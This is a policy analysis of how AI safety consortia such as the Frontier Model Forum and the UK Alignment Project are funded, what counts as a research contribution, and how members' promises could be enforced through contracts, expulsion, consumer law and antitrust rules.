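Some of the founders' money may have gone to a laboratory study that the FMF announced in June 2025, between the two rounds. The researchers planned to compare novices helped by AI with a control group limited to the internet, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The announcement gave an AISF email address for questions, which suggests that the fund was paying. An experiment with human participants in a working laboratory could plausibly cost several hundred thousand dollars.

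The FMF's published figures don't show what makes up the rest. It could be administration costs, or money set aside for projects but not yet awarded. The FMF might also have paid for some research out of its own budget, since the annual report mentions "direct funding to grantees" alongside the AISF.

What remains in the fund depends on how one fills that gap.

| Assumption | Amount left from $12 million |
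|---|---|
| The fund has paid for the two rounds and nothing else | At most $2.8 million |
| It has paid for the two rounds and lost 10% of its money, an invented figure, to administration | At most $1.6 million |
| The FMF's "more than $10m" all came from the fund | Less than $2 million |

Under any of these assumptions, the fund would need new money to repeat the 2025 round. The FMF plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. At the average size of the 2025 grants, $2 million would pay for about four projects.

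### Two tests that the fund paid for

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A person trying to do dangerous work would need to solve such problems as well as have textbook knowledge, which is easier to test. SecureBio's AI and biology team wrote the test's 322 questions, and experts checked them. The questions cover "dual-use" methods, which serve medical research but could also help someone cause harm. Many of these methods depend on what a scientist sees, so the test includes original photographs and microscope images.

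The Frontier Model Forum reports that the dataset is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. A developer can run the test on a new model and use the score to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Companies that paid nothing can also do this, and in this case their free riding benefits the public.

A high score on the test shows that a model can answer hard practical questions, but a beginner might still be unable to carry out the advice. The novice study addresses this by measuring what people achieve in the lab. Its findings could be dangerous, so an independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review them and decide whether and when to release them.

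Nemesys Insights built the other test, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework. It divides a possible biological attack into successive stages and uses about 1,000 prompts to find the stages where a model might give harmful help. Developers can use the results for each stage to see which kinds of answers to block first, while a single overall score would show only that a model was risky. The project includes a tool for running the benchmark and recommendations for reducing the risks.

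By the time of the annual report, SecureBio's test was in circulation, but release of the Nemesys dataset still depended on a review for information hazards, meaning the danger that publishing something would help an attacker. Such a delay is reasonable for this subject, but it means the grant had produced a finished test some time before people outside the project could use it.

### The change of administrator

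At first the Meridian Institute ran the fund separately from the companies, under the name Meridian Prime. It had an advisory committee of independent experts, specialists from AI companies and people experienced in giving grants. Meridian Prime's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024), a call for proposals, described the fund as independent of its funders and promised that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal.

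The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close, although the FMF dates the announcement to June. The consultancy had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. It blamed a shrinking supply of projects and a poor funding climate for US non-profits, neither of which was specific to AI. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September.

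The FMF began managing the AISF directly. Applicants in the second round waited about ten months, from the January deadline to the November awards, and Meridian's closure came midway through that period. The closure probably lengthened the wait, but the FMF has not given a reason for the wait. The money seems to have survived the closure, since the FMF awarded more than $5.2 million after Meridian was due to close.

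The FMF is a less independent host for the fund than Meridian was, since four of the firms represented on the FMF's board helped pay for the fund. The FMF said it selected the 2025 grants through "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers. Meridian had collected the proposals before it announced its closure, so any effect of the move on the choice of topics would be more likely to appear in later grants.

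The move should make the fund's spending easier to trace. When Meridian held the money, the AISF's grants did not appear in the FMF's tax return. The FMF awarded the 2025 grants itself, so they should appear in its return for the year to June 2026. The FMF signed its first return about seven and a half months after the end of the year it covered. A similar delay would put the 2026 return in early 2027.

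### New money and renewal in 2026

The FMF has published no sign of new money for the AISF in 2026. In August its page about the fund still listed two rounds of grants and plans for the remaining money. A month later its list of publications and news included no round or donation after the grants it announced in December 2025. The founders may have added money privately, but they announced their first contribution prominently and would have had little reason to hide another.

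The operating budget looks healthier, judging by the work it supports. The FMF published six issue briefs and a technical report between January and July 2026, so it must still have had staff. Its *Our mission* page names no source of funding other than members' fees.

The founders have not announced whether they renewed their support after three years, but all four were still taking part in late 2026. Senior staff from each of them, and from Amazon, endorsed a new method for rating "jailbreaks", repeatable ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The method combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it affects, and how easy it is to use and to discover. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed to the work, and Anthropic thanked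 security experts from across the member companies.

The founders have most likely continued their support, since a company that had stopped paying would probably not appear in such an announcement. The endorsements do not include how much they now pay or how long they have agreed to keep paying. The announcement quotes every company on the 2025 membership list except Meta. Meta's absence is weak evidence of anything, particularly because a three-year commitment starting when it joined would run until May 2027.

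## What counts as a contribution of research?

Membership fees and grants usually appear in financial accounts, but staff time, shared findings, computing power and model access often leave little public record. Such help can sensibly be counted as a contribution if it allowed someone outside the company's own product teams to do safety work. For example, the time an engineer spends drafting a shared biology test would count, but computing credits that expire unused would not.

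| Contribution | Usual supplier | Who controls its use | Typical public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Member companies | The employer chooses the people; the consortium organises the work | Finished documents, rarely names or hours |
| Shared findings | The company that finds a flaw or threat | That company decides what to share | A general statement that sharing took place |
| Computing power | Cloud providers and AI developers | The fund picks the projects; researchers run the experiments | A headline value, rarely the amount used |
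| Model access | The model's developer | The developer, which can limit or withdraw it | Sometimes a tester's published results |

### Staff time in the FMF's working groups

Member companies lend their experts to the FMF mainly through working groups. For its work on biology, the Frontier Model Forum held "bi-monthly" meetings of biosafety experts. They discussed how an attack might unfold, how to test a model, which results should trigger action and which safeguards to use. The meetings fed into three issue briefs:

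- The first, in December 2024, sorted biology tests by method and by subject, which makes it easier to see whether two companies have run the same kind of test.
- The second, in March 2025, proposed three levels of disclosure for test results: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private.
- The third, in May 2025, described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

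Some briefs lead to longer technical reports. In February 2025 the FMF published a brief on thresholds, the points at which a developer's own safety rules call for extra precautions. A technical report on risk categories and thresholds followed in June. It was one of four reports that year on how different companies could put such rules into practice.

These documents show that somebody did the work, but not how much each company contributed. The FMF's annual report does not state how many people each member sent or how long they worked. The contracts behind the US government's consortium at least name every participant.

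Time spent on the FMF's board should not count as research, because a board's job is to run the organisation. Four of the six directors listed in the annual report had policy or public affairs titles.

The Frontier Model Forum has kept publishing in 2026, with briefs on monitoring models' written reasoning, securing AI agents and testing models in several languages. Its latest joint product, the jailbreak rating framework, is open for public comment until 21 December.

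### Findings that companies share with one another

All the FMF's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The FMF had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Competitors need such protections partly because antitrust law limits what they can safely tell one another. The agreement covers three categories:

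- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended behaviour. Jailbreaks and poisoned training data are examples.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

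Sharing is voluntary, so a company could apparently sign the agreement and then share nothing. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full text is not public, so outsiders cannot check how, or whether, the FMF would enforce it. The comment also makes a good case for a private channel, since company lawyers may be more willing to let rivals see sensitive safety research than to let the public see it.

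In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that its members had used the channel to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts. These are the most concrete results in the update, because other people could eventually use them.

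The update contains no numbers, so one of the six members might have sent all the warnings. The FMF could publish the number of warnings, the number of companies that sent them and how often a recipient changed a safeguard in response, without describing any flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) plans to try voluntary information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) suggests that developers might also brief a government agency about a new capability or early test results, on terms that both sides find useful.

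Some of what the companies share also protects their profits. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three firms were using the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on theirs without permission. US officials reportedly estimate that this costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also argue that copied models may lack safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a deadly pathogen. That is a real safety concern, but the companies would have good commercial reason to share information about copying without it, so a tally of safety contributions should probably list this information separately.

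### Computing power, money and the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the best-documented example of companies giving both money and computing power to a joint fund. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs the project, which launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government did not say whether the £15 million included those credits.

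| Type of backer | At launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Public and research bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Philanthropic funders and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

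The newer backers helped add £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government credited Microsoft with "additional support" but gave no figure. Anthropic said at the launch that it was contributing computing resources, but the statement quoted in LatestLY's *Anthropic joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project to contribute compute resources* does not include an amount.

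OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists the company's grant as $7.5 million. None of the FMF's founders has published an equivalent figure for the AI Safety Fund. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much as the AI Safety Fund.

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent the fund more than 800 applications. The Institute shortlisted 101, and in February 2026 it announced 60 grants to projects in eight countries. It had planned to decide in November.

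Each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the UK AI Security Institute, which contributed staff time in this way. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full applications. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria, according to the Institute's *How to apply*.

OpenAI says its grant did not influence selection and only paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The fund did have more good proposals than money. Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist, wrote after reviewing the applications that about 100 were very promising and that funding was £13–17 million short. The additional £12 million did not quite cover the lower figure.

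Seven expert advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research. Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind also advises the fund, although Google is not one of its backers.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. In describing the selection, the Institute mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, but not whether Bengio took part. The field has so few leading specialists that such overlaps are hard to avoid, but a fund can easily publish who recused themselves from which decision.

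LawZero is using the funding to develop an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning. The funding also supports economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team that is testing a training method whose results may be easier to predict.

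CIFAR committed $1 million and chose four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One aims to estimate the risk of failures so rare that ordinary tests would never catch them. Each project receives $165,000 for a year, plus computing resources and expert support. The grants total $660,000, and the remaining $340,000 would fund all four projects for about another six months.

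Alignment Project grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Profit-making applicants may instead receive venture capital in return for a share of the company, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). An investor could get its money back with a profit, so the investment should not count in full alongside a grant.

**Computing support.** The Institute told applicants that it had a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers" and would explain later how it would distribute the AWS credits. Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* names one other provider, Anthropic. The fund now offers cloud credits, which let researchers rent computers for their own experiments, and API credits, which let them send requests to a company's model. Its announcements do not show how many credits researchers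 have used.

The Institute normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. At the end, grantees submit a final report, which the project's team checks against the promised results. This leaves a record that links each payment to a piece of work far more clearly than a list of workshop members could. Some of that record may stay private, because the funders decide case by case whether to restrict publication. Small research groups may struggle to pay salaries before the money arrives, though the Institute can make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

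In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The Institute now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. *The Alignment Project* lists the first round as over £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

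The Institute does not explain the change there. Irving and others from the team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution, a non-profit that will do its own alignment research. Their departure may have made a second round harder to run, but neither the fund's website nor Resolution's launch announcement connects the two.

### Model access that money cannot buy

Some safety research needs access that only a model's developer can grant, beyond the service any customer can buy. Researchers studying why a model behaves as it does may need "white-box" access, which lets them examine its internal workings. Other experiments involve retraining a leading model at full scale. Testers looking for dangerous abilities need the model before its public release, ideally in a version without its usual safeguards.

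When OpenAI announced its grant, it acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and substantial computing power. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving agrees that research with full white-box access or full-scale training is easiest inside an AI company. Irving used to believe that most useful safety research was of this kind, but now calls that "a bad take". Irving thinks company researchers have settled on a fairly narrow range of approaches and that independent groups can try others.

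Many of the Alignment Project's grants fit that argument, since an economist can develop a theory of incentives without examining the internals of any model. Testing the theory on the most capable systems is harder.

Joint funds do not appear to have solved this problem. The Alignment Project offers its grantees computing and API credits, while the Institute advertises "priority access to top models" for its own staff. The AI Safety Fund limited its first grants to research on models already in use. Neither fund has announced white-box access or early access to unreleased models for its grantees. This gap is surprising in the FMF's case because its members own many of the models that outside researchers most want to study.

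The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) might do better. Its founders want it to support outside organisations that test models before release, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. However, they have not yet launched it, and its support would not necessarily guarantee testers access to models.

Resolution's founders expect some companies to refuse to share their most advanced models with independent groups that lack strong security. They argue that a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. A consortium could presumably do the same by paying for one secure facility for researchers from different universities.

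Developers may also need the government's permission to provide a model. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Under such rules, a company might promise a model to a consortium and then be unable to deliver it on time. Hashim also suggests that access to models may attract outside experts to company jobs more than pay does, a sign of how much researchers value it.

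### Putting a price on help in kind

Suppose that Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, gives a university group cloud credits with a list price of $500,000. Larkfield's cost of providing the computing is 40% of the list price, including a share of the cost of its chips and buildings. The group uses 60% of the credits before they expire. These figures are also invented.

| Way of valuing the credits | Calculation | Value |
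|---|---|---|
| List price of all the credits | – | $500,000 |
| Larkfield's cost if the group had used them all | 40% of $500,000 | $200,000 |
| List price of the credits used | 60% of $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Larkfield's cost for the credits used | 40% of $300,000 | $120,000 |

The cost could be even lower if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, because Larkfield would then pay only for extra electricity and support. If those come to 10% of the list price, the credits used would cost Larkfield $30,000, and it could still truthfully announce $500,000 in support.

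The right figure depends on the question. Larkfield's cost shows how much the company gave up. The benefit to the researchers is closer to what they would have paid elsewhere for the computing they used, which is at most $300,000, or less if another provider offers a discount. The list price of all the credits is useful mainly as an upper limit.

The same uncertainty applies to the "up to £5 million" in credits from AWS, because the government did not explain how it valued them. If it used the list price and Larkfield's invented percentages applied, the credits would have cost Amazon £1.2 million, or £300,000 if Amazon used spare chips.

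Staff time is easier to price. If Larkfield lends two engineers for one day a week, and each costs it $500,000 a year in pay and benefits (an invented figure), the contribution costs $200,000 a year. But if the engineers spend that day on a test Larkfield needed anyway for its next model, the extra cost may be close to zero. The contribution can still be a good one, because the test could be very useful to other companies. An outsider judging it would want to know how many days the engineers worked, what skills they have and what they produced.

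API credits can be valued the same way as cloud credits, but white-box access has no list price because companies do not normally sell it. A dollar figure for it would be mostly guesswork. It is more informative to record which model and version the researchers received, how long they had it, what they could examine and whether they were free to publish.

Shared findings are the hardest contributions to value by cost. A warning about a new jailbreak might take an afternoon to write and save five other companies weeks of work, while a long report on a flaw those companies had already fixed would save them no work.

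## What happens if a member does not deliver?

A member that stops paying, or never provides the help it promised, would probably face little formal punishment. The published terms of AI consortia set very few penalties, and there is no well-known case of a consortium suing or expelling an AI company for failing to contribute. Private agreements may be stricter, and companies may settle such disputes quietly. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue grew by half in its second year, so firms evidently have reasons to pay other than avoiding penalties.

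### The incentive to hold back

Suppose six firms can fund shared safety research, and each dollar of research is worth 30 cents to every firm. Together they gain $1.80 from each dollar. A firm that pays a dollar by itself gets back only 30 cents, so it loses 70 cents.

Now suppose that each firm must decide whether to give $1 million.

| Firms that pay | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
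|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | Loses $700,000 | Gains $300,000 |
| 3 | Loses $100,000 | Gains $900,000 |
| 4 | Gains $200,000 | Gains $1.2 million |
| 5 | Gains $500,000 | Gains $1.5 million |
| 6 | Gains $800,000 | – |

A firm is $700,000 better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. If all six firms reason this way, nobody pays and each misses a gain of $800,000.

The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He described an exception, in which one member values the shared good enough to pay for it alone. If each dollar of research were worth $1.10 to the largest firm, that firm would fund some research even if no other member did. An AI developer that needs a biology test for its own next model may be in this position.

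Matching pledges can give Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, a reason to pay. If the other five firms each promise to add a dollar for every dollar Larkfield gives, each dollar it gives funds $6 of research. That research is worth $1.80 to Larkfield, so it gains by paying. Three matching firms would be enough, because $4 of research is worth $1.20 to Larkfield. With only two, the research would be worth 90 cents, so Larkfield would not pay. Without matching from the other firms, a philanthropist would have to add more than $2.33 to each of Larkfield's dollars to persuade it to pay.

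A fund could instead set a minimum total and collect nothing until pledges reach it. If the minimum is $6 million, each firm knows that the fund will fail without its $1 million. Once the other five have pledged, the sixth chooses between a gain of $800,000 and no gain. Getting the first five pledges is difficult, since one early pledge cannot bring the total to the minimum.

A lower minimum protects the fund against a single refusal but brings back free riding. With a $5 million minimum, five paying firms gain $500,000 each while the sixth gains $1.5 million without paying, so every firm would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. A minimum of $3 million is too low to work, because three paying firms would each lose $100,000.

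Neither the FMF nor the Partnership on AI publishes a condition of either kind. The AI Safety Fund's eight original funders announced their contributions as a single total, which might reflect a private understanding that each would pay if the others did.

Laboratory experiments suggest that penalties matter too. Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), put people into groups of four and gave them tokens to keep or share. Each shared token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, much like the 30 cents in the example. Contributions fell over repeated rounds. When players could spend some of their own money to reduce another player's earnings, contributions rose, and groups that stayed together came close to sharing everything. Companies that deal with one another for years may cooperate better than students in a laboratory, but they have much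 more money at stake.

### Suing for the money

A membership agreement is normally a contract, so the consortium could sue a firm for unpaid fees. Other members could probably sue only if the agreement gave them that right. A researcher who had hoped for a grant would almost certainly have no claim.

Fees are the easiest promise to enforce because they have a set amount and due date. Research help is harder to enforce because US courts rarely order anyone to perform personal services. They usually award money instead, so the consortium would have to prove what a missing engineer's work was worth. The FMF's duty to take part in workshops would be especially hard to enforce because it sets no minimum level of participation.

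A lawsuit might also cost more than it recovered. The FMF's revenue averaged $500,000 per member in FY2025, and a contested commercial case could use up much of that. The case could also put the members' private terms in public court files. Most boards would presumably negotiate first.

The position is less certain when a company announces a gift but signs no contract. US courts traditionally enforce a promise only if the recipient gave something in return or reasonably relied on it. Some courts relax this rule for charities, as two cases show:

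- In *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Company* (1974), the telephone company had pledged $15,000 to a new college in Iowa, which then failed. The Iowa Supreme Court held the company to its written pledge without requiring proof that the college had relied on it.
- In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to a synagogue. The synagogue had put the money in its budget, but the court did not think that was enough.

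The charity itself would normally bring such a case. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sometimes step in to protect charitable funds, but members of the public generally cannot.

These rules would help some AI bodies more than others. The FMF is a business association, so it could not count on the leniency courts show to charities. The Partnership on AI is a charity, but its corporate partners now give year by year, and a company that skips next year's gift may never have promised it. Larkfield's statement that "we commit resources to making AI safe" would very likely be unenforceable in any state, because no judge could work out how much Larkfield owed.

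### Suspension, expulsion and a board of payers

Expelling a member usually costs a consortium far less than suing one. The effect of expulsion depends on what the member would lose. A firm expelled from the FMF would presumably lose its director on the board, its place in the working groups and its access to the private channel for warnings about jailbreaks and attacks. A firm that left the Coalition for Secure AI would lose its votes, but its engineers could still join the technical work, which is open to everyone.

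A company can also leave before anyone expels it. Baidu, the Chinese search company, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 without any public penalty.

Expulsion also hurts the remaining members. If the FMF had expelled one of its six members in FY2025, and that firm paid the average fee, the FMF would have lost a sixth of its revenue. The other five would have stopped receiving that firm's warnings, and a company that neglects shared safety work may be the one whose warnings its rivals need most.

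The FMF's directors, who decide on penalties, come from the firms that fund it. A director who votes to punish another firm sets a precedent that the board could later apply to the director's own employer. Some of these firms have also invested heavily in other members: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic. The FMF's staff might be the first to notice a broken promise, but the same companies pay their salaries.

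The paying firms do have one strong reason to enforce the terms, because a free rider benefits at their expense. Five companies that have paid $500,000 each would probably press the sixth for its share. But a board made up of these firms is better at collecting fees than at enforcing promises of research help, because no director would have much reason to complain if all six firms sent fewer engineers than they had promised.

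Independent directors could help if the companies could not easily remove them. The consortium's rules could also make some decisions automatic instead of leaving them to the board, such as suspending a member's vote when a payment is 90 days late.

### False claims and bad publicity

A company that promotes a commitment it has not kept may break consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices.

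The FTC has used this power over an industry code. In 2012, it alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and had broken the code of an advertising industry group while publicly claiming to follow it. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. For a first offence under its general deception power, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, although breaking that order can bring large fines.

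Consortium dues would be a weak basis for such a case, because someone choosing a chatbot probably does not care whether its maker has paid the FMF. A claim that outside experts test every model before release would be a stronger basis, because it concerns the product. A company can also change its mind without having deceived anyone, so the FTC would look for evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after breaking it.

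State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law. Private citizens could once bring them more easily in California, where the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled in 2003 and agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. A year later, California voters limited private suits of this kind to people who had lost money or property.

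Investors can sue a listed company over a false statement only if it was important to the investment. An unpaid fee of $500,000 would be trivial to a company of Google's size, but a false claim about safety controls might be important, especially after a serious accident.

Journalists, employees and customers can damage a company's reputation without going to court. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control highly capable AI. Press reports in 2024 suggested that the team never received that share. OpenAI faced unfavourable coverage but no known legal penalty. Reporters could check that promise because it included a figure, but the FMF does not publish its fees, so they have no similar figure to check.

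### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits how rivals can enforce promises against one another. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They usually assess joint research under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition.

Congress encouraged joint research with a 1984 law, which it extended to joint production in 1993 and renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing its agreement and later loses an antitrust suit, it normally pays only for the actual loss instead of the usual three times the loss. The notice includes the members' names and the venture's purpose, which the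 government publishes.

The Act covers research, testing and the exchange of research results. It does not protect firms that divide up markets, or that exchange prices, costs or marketing plans beyond what the research reasonably requires. A venture can still be illegal if it harms competition more than it helps. Congress added similar protection for standards bodies in 2004, but not for the companies that take part in them.

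Six AI companies could develop a shared biology test with little antitrust risk. They would face much more risk if they agreed to delay their next models by three months, because customers would have fewer products to choose from. Sharing release dates could also create antitrust risk, even if they did it for safety reasons.

Governments have reason to be suspicious of some joint safety research, because firms that share the cost of progress can also relieve one another of the pressure to make it. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls. It alleged that the firms had, in effect, agreed that none of them would get ahead of the rest. They settled without admitting the charge and agreed not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

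Expulsion can also raise antitrust questions. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office supplies dealer. The US Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, but it left room for a stricter approach if a group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The FMF could probably defend expelling a firm that had not paid, but a body whose approval a company needed to sell its models would have to be much more careful.

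Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government in September 2026 to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI companies could work together on safety. President Trump signed a safety accord with six companies later that month. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not enforce the antitrust restrictions. State attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

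### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The chemical industry tried joint self-regulation after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which firms had to accept as a condition of membership. It had general principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

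In its early years, the programme relied on members to report their own progress to the association, which did not require outside audits. A firm could therefore sign up, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions figures that US factories must report to the government, for 1987 to 1996. The firms that joined tended to be more polluting to begin with. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly.

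The study has important limits. Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Non-members may also have copied the programme's methods, which would hide some of its benefits. Cutting emissions was also only one of the programme's goals.

Later research was more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants had about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have had outside the programme. In a separate paper, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two thirds. One possible explanation is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. Firms may keep a joint promise quite well without penalties if it also protects their own property.

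The association later began to require independent certification. The FMF's published terms resemble the earlier version of Responsible Care, since they require firms to show a record on safety when they apply but set no penalty for falling behind. Six companies can watch one another more easily than well over a hundred can, but AI safety work has no equivalent of the public emissions data that King and Lenox could use for every large plant.

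### FINRA and fees that firms cannot refuse

Brokers in the United States have much less choice, because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm therefore cannot free ride by staying out. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses their staff and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explained.

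FINRA publishes the formulas for its fees. Its main regular charges are:

- a share of each firm's gross revenue, at rates that vary with the firm's size;
- a yearly amount for each registered employee;
- a small charge on sales of shares and some other securities.

A large firm pays FINRA far more in fees than a small one. FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC, which can suspend the change and review it.

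If a firm does not pay, FINRA can send it a notice giving it 21 days to pay or ask for a hearing. If the firm does neither, FINRA can suspend or cancel its membership. A broker without membership generally cannot deal with the public, so the firm could lose its whole business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's by-laws also require its board, unlike the FMF's, to have more governors from outside the industry than from inside it. This makes it harder for firms to protect one another, although the industry still has strong influence.

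Government oversight protects the brokers too. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would likely succeed in arguing that a private body could not constitutionally hold that power without government review. A private AI regulator with the power to shut companies out of the market would probably face the same challenge.

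The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a self-regulatory body for futures trading, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees one that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. Fortune (2026) is therefore too narrow in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. Congress could create an AI version under an agency other than the SEC.

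### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. The AI companies would fund it, and it would examine the most capable models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The Straits Times reported that Hassabis expected the body to need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to hire leading experts and pay for computing power.

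Companies would at first voluntarily submit their models for review by the proposed watchdog, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Review could later become a condition of selling a model. The watchdog would develop the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier", and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community, Fortune reported.

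The voluntary stage has the same weakness as the six-firm example. A company that joins pays for the testing and may delay its release, while a rival that stays out can launch sooner and still benefit from any public trust the testing creates. Compulsory reviews would remove that advantage, but they would need a law or other government backing.

The heads of the other leading companies preferred different arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three of them:

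- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to advanced models and markets to make them comply.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has less government backing than any of these. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, as Stan reported. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

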